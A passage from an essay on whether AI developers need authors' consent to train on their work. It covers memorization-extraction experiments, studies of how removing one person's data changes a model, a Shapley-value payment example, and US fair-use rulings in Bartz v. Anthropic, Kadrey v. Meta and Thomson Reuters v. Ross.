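The researchers count a passage as memorized if the model's probability of producing it is above about 1 in 10²¹. Someone making a thousand tries a second would need longer than the age of the universe to produce a passage near that threshold. This subject usually needs a stricter sense of "memorized", in which someone could reconstruct the passage. The least likely passages barely qualify in that sense, because only a person who already has the book can detect them. An author who asks whether their book is in the model therefore can't get a yes-or-no answer. Some passages come out on request, others would come out only after enormous effort, and others have left a trace that nobody could turn back into text.

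### What the tests cannot settle

All of these tests deliberately try to extract text, so they don't show how often ordinary users see a memorized passage without seeking it. The test with 50-token openings would be an impractical way to pirate a book, since you would need half the book to get the other half. Cooper and colleagues say that easier ways to pirate books exist. They also point out that if a million users each typed the same opening, about 1,000 of them could expect to receive a passage with an extraction probability of 0.1%. But none of these experiments measured how often people type such openings, so a developer that says its product rarely recites books to its customers may be right.

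A failed extraction attempt doesn't show that a model hasn't stored a text. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, but nearly 80% with 800-token openings. GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing the Harry Potter book at the end of the first chapter, and a more intensive attempt on several books recovered more.

Tests that look only for exact matches also miss text that models repeat with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller Llama model continued a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly 14.3% of the time, and produced two slightly altered versions 14.8% and 6.7% of the time. The chance of getting a near-verbatim copy was therefore at least 35.8%. Allowing similar small differences in Wikipedia articles raised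 the share of passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

So the 0.38% for *Sandman Slim* is good evidence that Kadrey's sentences are hard to extract from Llama 3.1 70B, but it doesn't prove that the model has kept nothing else from the book. The strongest evidence of that kind concerns Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*. When Cooper and colleagues compared it with a later novel of his, only one passage was above the dividing line. Even then, they hold that a passage below the line may be stored in a way their test doesn't reveal.

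These experiments tested published books, so they don't measure how much models repeat private people's writing. A forum post that appears once in the data lacks the duplication that helps a model memorize a bestseller. But GPT-2 printed a stranger's telephone number, so the fact that models repeated little of *Sandman Slim* doesn't show that a person's forum posts about her illness are safe.

### Whether the right to be asked can depend on fame

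Under the repaired parity argument, only people whose work a model reproduces have a claim. For Llama 3.1 70B, J. K. Rowling would have a claim and Kadrey would have none, or almost none, although Meta took both novels from the same pirated collection and used them for the same purpose. Against Llama 1 65B, Rowling's claim would cover about a quarter of the book. Against Pythia 12B, which its developers also trained on Books3, she would have practically no claim. Her actions and her book are the same in all three cases.

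A defender can reply that claims often depend on luck. Whether a builder needs to consult his neighbour may depend on whether her house happens to stand where his wall would block its light. A model is more likely to reproduce a famous author's book, so she has more at stake, and it isn't absurd to give her a stronger claim. But the builder can check where the house stands before he starts, while a developer has to train the model to find out which books it reproduces.

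The experiments weaken that last point, because they suggest that a developer could make a fair guess about which books its model will memorize. Liu and colleagues compared the number of ratings each book had on Goodreads with how much of it the models recalled, and found a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The three systems they tested recalled largely the same books, so a developer could learn from other companies' models. It could also count the copies of each book in its own data. It might then ask only the writers of the few thousand books its model was most likely to memorize.

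This would be a sensible precaution, but it's a poor way to decide who is entitled to refuse. A correlation of 0.70 leaves about half the variation in ranking unexplained, so the developer would miss some books that the model later reproduced. The authors the developer did ask would mostly be those who already have agents and publishers to defend them. That may be acceptable if the only reason for asking is the risk of reproduction, since an obscure novelist runs less risk. But if the reason is that the book is hers and the developer wants to use it, her sales are irrelevant.

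Duplication makes clearer how objecting to reproduction differs from objecting to any use without consent. Suppose an author has a claim to be asked only if her book appears many times in the data. Her claim would then depend largely on fans and pirates, many of whom copied the book without asking her, and the developer could cancel it by deleting all the copies but one. Someone who thinks the only wrong is reproducing a book can accept this, because deleting duplicates makes the model less likely to repeat it. But for someone who thinks an author may refuse to let a developer use her book at all, deleting the extra copies changes nothing, because the developer still trains on the one that is left.

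An output filter is harder to treat as an answer to an author's claim to be consulted, because it acts after the model has trained on her work. A hospital that locks its freezer of leftover tissue protects its patients better than one that leaves it open. But the lock doesn't make up for not asking if the hospital needed their consent to store the tissue, and it may be all the hospital owes them if it didn't. Likewise, a filter can satisfy an author's claim not to have her book reproduced, but it doesn't settle whether she had a claim over the training.

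A filter satisfies even the narrower claim only while it works. Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a Harry Potter book from three commercial systems, and Liu and colleagues recovered text that GPT-4o had seemed not to contain. Some developers also let customers train their models further, so they don't fully control whether a book stays hidden. An author who relies on a filter needs the company to maintain it for as long as anyone uses the model, and she has few ways to check that it does.

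Compensation can handle most of these difficulties. A developer could pay authors in proportion to how much of their work its models reproduce, and a court or collecting body could set a somewhat arbitrary threshold, as lawmakers do with speed limits. By that standard, the results favour developers in most cases, because most of the models tested had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. But a threshold can't settle whose permission a developer should seek before training. Llama 3.1 70B holds 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* if researchers are allowed 100,000 tries at extracting the text, and 68.5% if they are allowed any number. Whether Meta should have asked Dan Brown before training can hardly depend on how many tries a researcher later makes.

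## Removal experiments: how much one person's data changes a model

Extraction shows what a model has kept of a book, but not whether the book changed how the model behaves. Researchers test this by retraining the model without the book and checking whether it behaves differently. A developer that compares its contributors to the smoker needs such a result, unless it trained with strict differential privacy.

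### Training again without one item

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) extends Feldman's memorization score to measure how one training item affects a model's performance on other cases. An item's influence on a test case is the model's chance of getting that case right with the item in training, minus its chance without it. The measure uses probabilities because training is partly random, so two models can differ even if they learned from the same data. A single retraining is therefore weak evidence of an item's influence. To estimate influence with a typical error of ten percentage points, a researcher needs about 100 runs per item, or about five million runs for a collection of 50,000 pictures. Even a small test described in *LoRIF* (2026), which measured the effects of 50 passages on the smallest version of GPT-2, took 2,550 training runs.

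Feldman and Zhang reduced the computation by training thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. Each picture is left out of the training data for about 30% of the models, so the same models can be used to estimate every picture's influence. Other methods train only one model and estimate from its weights what a removal would have changed. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, think the existing methods are still too unreliable for practical use. The methods also do worse when the data is redundant, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026).

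Some individual training items clearly affect what a model gets right. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 cases in which one training picture raised the chance of classifying one test picture correctly by at least 15 percentage points. These cases involved 1,462 test pictures, about 3% of the total, and 1,298 of those had only one such training picture. When Feldman and Zhang removed every training picture with this much influence from a smaller collection, accuracy on the affected test pictures fell from 72% to 45%, while overall accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%.

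### Removing a picture, a person or an artist

Those models label pictures, while Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing random noise step by step. They avoided retraining by building each generator from many smaller models and averaging their predictions. Suppose there are four small models and six pictures, and each picture is used to train a different pair of models. Switching off the two models trained on the first picture removes all its influence, and each of the other five pictures was still used to train at least one of the remaining models. Dai and Gifford then regenerated the output from the same noise and measured how much it had changed. They repeated this for every item in the training data and recorded the largest change from any single removal.

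They built 24 generators from seven public image collections, using between 256 and 162,770 training images. The largest change shrank steadily as the collections grew, including when they removed all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. A generator trained on 1,336 artworks made an image that most resembled a 15th-century painting possibly by Robert Campin, and removing all of Campin's work changed the image a great deal. Another generator, trained on 50,000 artworks, made an image that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's work left the image almost unchanged.

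To check that their design hadn't produced the effect, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch and found the same trend. In a test on black-and-white images of digits, 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed exactly the same whichever item they removed.

The researchers conclude that tracing a picture to one image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's commercial generators. This is an extrapolation, because some of those generators learned from about a billion images, thousands of times more than the largest collection tested. The researchers also acknowledge that large generators still occasionally produce near-copies of training pictures, perhaps once in a million outputs. It is an open question whether the trend holds for language models.

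A limit that matters more for a living artist is that Dai and Gifford tested text prompts on faces, not art, so their results don't show what happens when a user asks for a picture in Jones's style. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) reports that image models imitate an artist more closely when the training data contains more of that artist's images. Removing one illustrator's work might therefore leave nearly all of a model's pictures unchanged but make it worse at imitating her when users ask for her by name.

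### What a language model loses

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, measured the effect of whole books on commercial language models. They couldn't retrain the models, so they compared 6,349 books in the pirated Books3 collection with 6,567 outside it. They hid a character's name in a passage and asked each model to supply it. A book's year of publication strongly affected whether it was in Books3, and they used this to separate the effect of inclusion from other differences between the books. Inclusion raised accuracy on this test by about 21–23% for OpenAI's GPT models and by 7–9% for most of the others.

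The effect was larger for less popular books. Models can learn about a famous novel from reviews and summaries, but what they learn about an obscure one depends more on having the book itself in the training data. So although the obscure novelist's book is harder to extract than the famous novelist's, including it may make more difference to what the model learns about it. *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* objects that guessing names isn't a kind of performance anyone should care about, and that other researchers had already used the test to show memorization. This is a good objection to using the results to set a price for books, but it doesn't undermine the finding that including a single book has a detectable effect on a model.

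Removing even a large amount of text may barely change a model's scores on general tests. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained small language models with and without text from websites that had told AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Excluding those sites removed 8% of the text, and the average score on ten tests of general knowledge went from 42.5% to 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6%. They think other sites had republished much of the news. But leaving out major biomedical publishers did lower the models' scores in biomedicine.

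In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) estimated which of 16 artistic styles had contributed most to a generated picture. They note that adding up the effects of single images doesn't give the effect of a whole style, because the images interact. Their method instead makes a model forget one style at a time, which is much faster than retraining it without that style. The method picked the same top style as retraining in 45.6% of cases, compared with about 6% for random guessing. A fund that paid artists this way would still send the largest payment to the wrong style more than half the time.

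Leaving a style out of the original training may not protect it either. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained an image model almost entirely on photographs, then trained it further on between 9 and 50 paintings by one artist. In a comparison of style, 76.2% of participants preferred its imitations to those of Stable Diffusion, which had trained on millions of artworks and was given only the artist's name. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o further on the books of one author at a time, using only two books for Tony Tulathimutte. In this further training, one person's work can change a model greatly even when the model repeats little of it word for word.

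### If leaving you out changes nothing

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview that "individual creators or publishers tend to overestimate the value" of their content, as Tangermann, in *Zuckerberg Says It’s Fine to Train AI on Your Data*, reports. The removal experiments suggest a more careful argument:

1. If a model would have produced the same outputs without your work, your work did not affect them.
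2. A developer owes you nothing for work that did not affect what its model produces.
3. Leaving out any one person's work changes almost nothing that a large model produces.
4. So the developer owes you nothing, or almost nothing.

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai states something very close to the first premise, though about attribution rather than debts. If the argument works for one person, it works for everyone in the training data, so the developer would owe nobody anything, even though removing everyone's data would leave no model.

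The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. If an act has no effect whenever the result would have been the same without it, then neither of them did anything to him, even though together they killed him. Jones's landscapes may be in the same position. Leaving them out changes nothing because other painters supply the same features, and the same is true of each of those painters. So the first premise is false, unless "affect" means only "make a difference that nobody else's work would have made".

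In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current running through a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference from one press, but together the presses cause severe pain. Parfit held that each torturer acts wrongly, because each act belongs to a set of acts that together do great harm. He also imagined a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart to be shared among a thousand thirsty wounded men. Each pint gives each man only an extra thousandth of a pint, but it would be absurd to say that the people who poured the water gave the men nothing.

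Contributors to a model resemble the people in Parfit's example who each give a little water. The developer took all the works itself, so it has a weaker defence than any one of Parfit's torturers, who can at least say that other people pressed the other buttons. Similarly, someone who steals one cent from each of a million bank accounts has $10,000, and can't defend the theft by saying that none of the account holders noticed.

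But the bank thief clearly steals, because the account holders own the money. It is disputed whether authors have a similar claim against training. English wouldn't exist without the millions of people who have spoken it, but nobody owes them a fee for using it. Similarly, a student who had never read anyone's books couldn't write a novel. So the fact that no model would exist without people's data doesn't prove that they had a right to refuse. Parfit's cases show only that a tiny contribution is no excuse for ignoring a claim that someone does have.

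### Three dollars each

Payment is easier to work out. Jia and Nagaraj mention a reported price of $60 million a year for AI companies' access to the posts on Reddit. Imagine a forum that gets the same price for posts by 20 million people. Suppose the buyer will pay in full as long as it gets at least 90% of the posts, and proportionally less below that. If everyone has written the same amount, withdrawals have these effects:

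| People who withdraw | Price of the remaining posts | Loss to the forum per person who withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million | $0 |
| 2 million | $60 million | $0 |
| 11 million | $30 million | $2.73 |
| 20 million | $0 | $3.00 |

If the forum paid each person the amount it would lose if that person withdrew, it would pay everyone nothing and keep the whole $60 million. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging how much each person adds to the price over every order in which people could be added one at a time. In any order, each of the first 18 million people adds about $3.33, and each of the last 2 million adds nothing. Each person is among the first 18 million in 90% of the orders, so each person's average is $3, and the 20 million payments add up to $60 million.

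Parfit rejected the idea that each person's contribution to a joint rescue is an equal share of the lives saved, but his point is about what each person should do next. If enough people are already on their way to save a group of trapped miners, one more rescuer does more good by helping someone else. The forum has to decide how to divide money it has already received, and the fact that no single contributor was needed is a poor reason for it to keep everything.

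The method would also pay more to anyone whose posts the buyer couldn't replace, such as the only person in the data with a rare disease. But most people would get about $3 a year, which might not cover the cost of finding and paying them. Few would bother to negotiate over it on their own.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

If leaving one person out changes nothing, the developer loses nothing by doing so, apart from the work of finding her data. So the developer can't use the negligible-contribution argument against someone who asks to be excluded, and can't easily say that her refusal would weaken the model. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that even thousands of refusals may do little damage to a model's general knowledge, though refusals by biomedical publishers would do more.

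For the same reason, one refusal gives her no bargaining power, and it may achieve little else. After Fan and colleagues removed the sites that had opted out, some *New York Times* text remained in the data because other sites had republished it. If she wants the model never to use her words, the developer also has to look for copies. But if she only wants not to take part, her refusal can succeed even if no output changes.

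As the table shows, people who want to be paid do better acting together, but the group has to be large or hold something the buyer can't get elsewhere. News publishers seem to meet neither condition for general knowledge, at least with small models like the ones Fan and colleagues trained, while biomedical publishers are better placed. Illustrators have a further problem, because a model can pick up an artist's style from a few dozen pictures after its main training, and an agreement that covered only the main training wouldn't protect them from that.

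Law professor Matthew Sag argues, in a brief he asked a New York court to accept, that individual rights are poorly suited to addressing collective harms (Sag 2026, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*). That may be a reason to deny each author a separate lawsuit over a whole market's losses, but it is equally a reason to let authors bargain as a group, through a union or a collecting body.

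Collective bargaining can't replace individual consent in every case. The forum's members could vote to accept $3 each, and that might settle what the forum owes them for the use of their posts. But if the private person has a claim over what she wrote about her illness, other people's votes can't waive it for her, so she would still need her own way to refuse.

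## American court rulings on training and fair use

In the United States, an author who wants to stop a developer from training on her book usually has to sue for copyright infringement, and the developer usually answers that its copying was fair use. If the judge agrees, the developer needs no permission and pays nothing. In June 2025, two judges of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on this defence within two days of each other, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*. Both ruled that the training in their cases was fair use, but Chhabria added that in most cases like Meta's the developer would probably be breaking the law.

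### Four factors

Congress told courts to consider four things when they decide whether a use is fair:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work;
3. how much of the work the user copied;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the factors together. On the first factor, they mainly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. The Supreme Court has called the fourth "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". The defendant has to prove that the use was fair.

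Long before chatbots, judges applied these factors to companies that copied works to analyse them. In 1992 an appeals court sided with a video game company that had copied a console maker's code to learn how to make games for the console. Later courts allowed search engines to copy pictures and show small versions of them, and excused a company that copied students' essays to check for plagiarism. In 2015 another appeals court approved Google Books. Even a determined user could collect at most 16% of a book in snippets, mostly scattered, and the judges warned that a continuous 16% would raise a very different question.

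Sag, whose brief in the OpenAI litigation defends this line of cases, concludes from them that copying is fair use when it does not communicate an author's expression to a new audience, unless it significantly harms the market for the work. This rule is close to the repaired parity argument, on which a developer wrongs an author only by replaying her work, but that argument has no exception for market harm. The judges disagree about this exception.

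### Bartz: a library of pirated books

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections. Later it also spent many millions of dollars on print books, many of them used, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It put all the digital copies into a central library that it planned to keep forever, and copied selections from it to train its models. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction authors sued.

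Alsup ruled separately on each kind of copying. He held that training was "exceedingly transformative" and fair, and that scanning the purchased books was also fair because Anthropic only replaced each paper copy with a digital one and gave no copies away. Building a permanent library from pirated books was not fair. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes him as adding that pirating a book one could have obtained lawfully is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer trains on the copy at once and then discards it. But he didn't decide the case on that rule, since Anthropic had kept pirated books that it never meant to train on again. A developer that pirates books, trains on them and then deletes them can therefore still argue that it did nothing unlawful.

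The authors also said that Anthropic's models contained compressed copies of their books. Alsup assumed this was true, and even accepted that a model could have recited the books if asked. This did not change his fair use ruling, because Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users, and the authors did not allege that anyone had received a copy from Claude. Two or three months later, Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter book from a Claude model. An author with evidence like that would have a different case from the one Alsup decided.

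The authors also complained that Claude would help other people write books that competed with theirs. Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would cause "an explosion of competing works". In his view, copyright law does not protect authors against that kind of competition. Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance, an association of creators and copyright owners, told Law360, a legal news service, that Alsup had asked the wrong question. Kupferschmid said an output's similarity to the original matters for infringement, but the fair use question is whether the output serves the same purpose.

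### Three thousand dollars a book

Anthropic still faced claims over the pirated library, which it settled with authors and publishers for $1.5 billion. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* puts the lawyers' fees at roughly $101.5 million. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the payout was too small. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, a law firm's summary of the case, the agreement covers only Anthropic's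 past liability for pirated works.

The payment doesn't depend on what any model memorized. If Anthropic pirated both the famous novelist's book and the obscure novelist's, each book earns about $3,000, even if Claude can recite one and has memorized hardly a sentence of the other. If Anthropic had instead bought and scanned a used copy of the obscure novelist's book, she would get nothing from the settlement or the sale, and she would have had no more say than if the book had been pirated. The ruling protects an author's real interest in having people obtain her book lawfully, but a developer can fully respect that interest without asking her anything.

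### Kadrey: fifty words

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for downloading their books from "shadow libraries", which offer free copies of books regardless of copyright, and training its Llama models on them. They argued that Llama could reproduce pieces of their books. Meta had trained its models not to output memorized text, and when its expert tried to make them do so, no model produced more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert got the Llama model most prone to repetition to produce 50 tokens in 60% of tests, but conceded that no model could reproduce a significant percentage of a book.

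Chhabria held that an output this small can't threaten sales, and noted that Google Books had shown its users far more. His finding agrees with later experiments, in which researchers could extract almost none of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The finding would not carry over to the first Harry Potter book, since Chhabria also wrote that a model able to generate significant portions of a book would threaten its market.

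Chhabria did not accept that a model learns only things that nobody owns. Meta said it had used the books for their "functional elements", as the video game company had used the console maker's code. He replied that a model learns from word order, word choice, grammar and syntax, which are how people express ideas. Llama needed good writing, whereas Google's search tool would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish. His account describes training better than the claim that models extract mere statistics. But it did little to help the authors, because the second fair use factor seldom decides a case and counts for less once a work has been published. He also held that nobody can own a style, so Llama's ability to imitate the authors did not count against Meta.

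Some law professors argued that training a model on a book is like a person reading it, so Meta had used the books for their ordinary purpose, which would make the use less transformative. A developer that says its model reads as students do risks conceding this point. Chhabria rejected the comparison because training involves predicting missing words and correcting the errors billions or trillions of times, which is not how anyone reads, and produces a tool that any number of people can use to write. This difference between a model and a student helped Meta on the first fair use factor but counted against developers on the fourth.

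### Market dilution

Chhabria thought the authors had overlooked their best argument. A model that has learned from books can help people produce an enormous number of new ones quickly and easily. Even without copying anything, the new books can take sales from those the model learned from, or bury them so deep in online shops that nobody finds them. He called this harm market dilution.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria expected the market harm from AI-generated works to vary. He thought readers who want Agatha Christie would go on buying her books, but a flood of generated mysteries could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He thought romance and spy novels were more exposed than memoirs, and news more exposed than most fiction.

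Only the harm from training on copyrighted books counts. Suppose a novelist would sell 1,000 copies a year if there were no language models, 800 if models were trained only on books out of copyright, and 650 if they were trained on copyrighted books as well. The relevant loss is 150 sales. A court would need evidence for all of these numbers, and the plaintiffs offered almost none. They left dilution out of their complaint and their own motion, and later pointed to reports that AI-written books were flooding Amazon. They did not show that Llama had written such books, that the books competed with theirs, or that training on copyrighted books had made the problem worse. Meta had evidence that releasing Llama 3 had no visible effect on sales, so it won. Chhabria stressed that he was deciding only the claims of these thirteen plaintiffs and was not declaring Meta's training lawful.

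Under the dilution theory, an author's complaint has nothing to do with reproduction. A model is more likely to reproduce a famous novelist's book, as in the extraction experiments, but dilution may hurt obscure novelists more, because their readers may settle for something similar.

The dilution theory has the same gap as Goetze's argument from scale, since leaving out one novelist's book would hardly reduce her losses. Chhabria partly closes it by relying on the established rule that courts, on the fourth factor, consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, as well as what this defendant did to this plaintiff. This is close to Parfit's reasoning about the torturers. But if every other author had willingly licensed their books, the novelist would have no lawsuit. Dilution gives judges a reason to make a developer pay for using her book without a licence,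 but it doesn't explain what the developer did to her in particular.

Chhabria called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt", because one person with a language model can generate countless books. But Alsup has a point, since no author has ever had a claim against a school for training writers who compete with her. I think Chhabria reads the fourth fair use factor better, because it concerns the effect on the market and doesn't require that the competing works be copies. Still, Alsup's comparison shows that competition alone wrongs nobody, so an author who relies on dilution needs another reason why this use of her book required her agreement.

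The judges also differed over piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use that later training did not justify. Chhabria thought a court must judge a download by its final purpose. He said that a researcher who downloads pirated books to write an article about shadow libraries is almost certainly making fair use of them, and that Meta's purpose was also transformative. He did not decide a separate claim that Meta had distributed parts of the books to others while downloading them.

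### A search engine that never showed a headnote

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer, although the developer's product never showed users the disputed material. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service for searching court opinions. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each opinion, and clicking a headnote takes the user to the passage it came from. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a rival search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million opinions, which nobody owns. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, describes the system as returning only judges' words and writing nothing new.

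To teach its system which passages answer which questions, Ross used about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the passage they marked "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. For 2,243 headnotes, the trial judge found the questions so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could deny that they were copied.

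That judge, Stephanos Bibas, had refused in 2023 to decide fair use without a jury. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025) he changed his mind and ruled against Ross, and on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his decision. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to become a direct competitor. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ross had closed five years before the appeal ruling and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

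On the repaired parity argument, Thomson Reuters should have had no complaint, because no user received a headnote. A defender of that argument could reply that the copying took place in the memos, before training began. But every developer copies works before training, so this reply would defeat the defence in nearly every other case too. The better explanation of the ruling is that the system learned what makes headnotes useful. Westlaw's editors had matched points of law to the passages that support them, and Ross trained its system on many of those matches, so its users benefited from the editors' judgement without seeing their sentences. The ruling shows that, in American law at least, a developer can lose even if its system only learned.

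In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the idea, since protecting it would amount to giving someone the idea. The objection has some force because Westlaw tells its editors to be brief and accurate, and they generally follow the court's own language, which leaves them few ways to state a rule of law. But Bibas counted only headnotes whose wording differed clearly from the opinion's, so there was at least one other way to put each of those points. The criticism is more troubling if Ross mainly gained the links between questions and passages, because copyright in the wording would then be an odd reason to stop it.

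The case may not help novelists much. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect others to test its reasoning soon. Llama helps people with recipes, tax questions and emails, and Meta did not build it to replace *Sandman Slim*. Someone who trained a model on one novelist's books to sell imitations would be much closer to Ross's position.

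### The OpenAI litigation

The largest pending case combines suits by authors, *The New York Times* and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies say that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers reply that this is unlicensed copying to make competing products. They assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein, in Manhattan, to decide the matter without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November and had not ruled by mid-November.

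Sag's brief formally supports neither party, but most of it favours the developers. The Copyright Alliance filed one for the publishers. They disagree on nearly every point:

| Question | Sag | Copyright Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | Yes, profoundly. Courts should look at outputs under realistic conditions. | No, and the answer wouldn't settle the case anyway. |
| Do lost licence fees count as harm? | No. Owners can't control the market for a transformative use. | Yes. Owners already sell licences for training. |
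| What do earlier cases show? | *Bartz* and *Kadrey* follow two decades of rulings. | Google Books was different, and a 2023 Supreme Court decision undermines the rulings that developers cite. |
| Do pirated sources matter? | Only for the fourth factor. | They should weigh heavily against fair use. |

In 2023, the Supreme Court sided with the photographer whose picture of Prince Warhol had used for his portraits. The Court emphasized that a new work with the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it, even if the new work looks different. That reasoning helps a newspaper whose readers now get their news from a chatbot more than it helps a novelist, because few people ask a chatbot for a novel instead of reading hers.

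Sag's "realistic conditions" test would make many extraction experiments less important, but a court that adopts it will need evidence of how often ordinary customers receive memorized text, which those experiments don't provide.

The dispute over licensing bears most directly on permission. The Alliance lists deals, including OpenAI's with the publisher Axel Springer and Amazon's with *The New York Times*. Sag answers that developers buy some licences to get access to material or to avoid a lawsuit, so these don't prove that there is a wider market for permission to train. He also calls licensing at the scale of the internet impossible. Meta's experience partly supports him. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but the company found that individual authors usually held the rights, that no organization could license them collectively, and that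 some publishers ignored its enquiries. Chhabria expected these obstacles to shrink once developers had to choose between paying for books and doing without them. This seems plausible for books, but not for millions of pseudonymous forum posts.

Even a thriving market for training data wouldn't settle whether its sellers are entitled to their fees. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of the fee she would have charged for that use, so if judges always counted this as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case. Chhabria therefore refused to count lost fees for a transformative use. Bibas, however, in a passage that Sookman quotes in *AI training, copyright infringement and fair use* (2025), did count a potential market in data for training legal AI. Chhabria's point also holds outside the law. The obscure novelist can't show that she was entitled to refuse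 by pointing to the money she would have made from agreeing, because she could have charged for permission only if a developer needed it.

### What fair use can show about consent

A developer that wins on fair use may still have wronged the author whose work it copied. Congress wrote that a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright", which suggests that the author never had a right against it. But courts proceed as if she did. Meta didn't dispute that it had copied the thirteen authors' books in a way that infringed their rights on its face, and it then had to justify the copying. If the author did have a right, fair use justifies infringing it, much as an emergency justifies a hiker in breaking into a cabin.

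Courts don't have to choose between these views, because a fair user pays nothing under either. But the views differ morally. If the obscure novelist never had a claim against training, the developer owes her nothing. If she had a claim that public benefits outweighed, the developer may still owe her something, as the hiker seems to owe the cabin's owner. We can't tell which view is true from a ruling that training was fair.

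Fair use also serves a purpose that has little to do with consent. Chhabria says that copyright exists above all to preserve the incentive to create, so a judge asks whether people will keep writing rather than whether a particular writer agreed. The private person who posted about her illness probably holds the copyright in those posts, but she never meant to sell them, so she loses no sales to training. Because she had already published them, the law's special concern for an author's control over first publication would not help her either. The developer would very likely win without the court considering anything she minds about. The verdict would be correct as copyright law, but it would hardly help settle whether someone should have asked her.

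Chhabria similarly doubted that bad faith should matter much, because it concerns "the morality of the secondary user" and not the public value of the use. Anyone making a moral argument about consent, however, has to consider the user's morality.

A developer's defeat also doesn't prove that authors may refuse. Chhabria wrote that when fair use fails, the defendant usually pays for a licence, and has to stop only if it can't or won't pay. He had no reason to consider an author who would refuse at any price, because all thirteen said they were open to licensing. Of the three cases, only *Ross* involved a refusal. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters said it had denied Ross a licence before the contractor used its headnotes. But Thomson Reuters was a large company protecting its main product from a competitor, which is very different from a novelist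 who doesn't want to take part.

The rulings record why two developers stopped asking for licences. An Anthropic employee wrote to major publishers about licences in 2024, let the conversations lapse, and bought print books in bulk instead. Meta found licensing burdensome, which is one of the two reasons O'Neil distinguishes for not seeking consent. But Meta gave up its remaining efforts only after confirming that a pirate library already held most of the books that certain publishers could have licensed to it. That is a much worse reason than the burden of asking. Finding patients' tissue in another institution's storage would not justify a hospital in no longer seeking their consent.

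## European cases on whether a trained model contains copies

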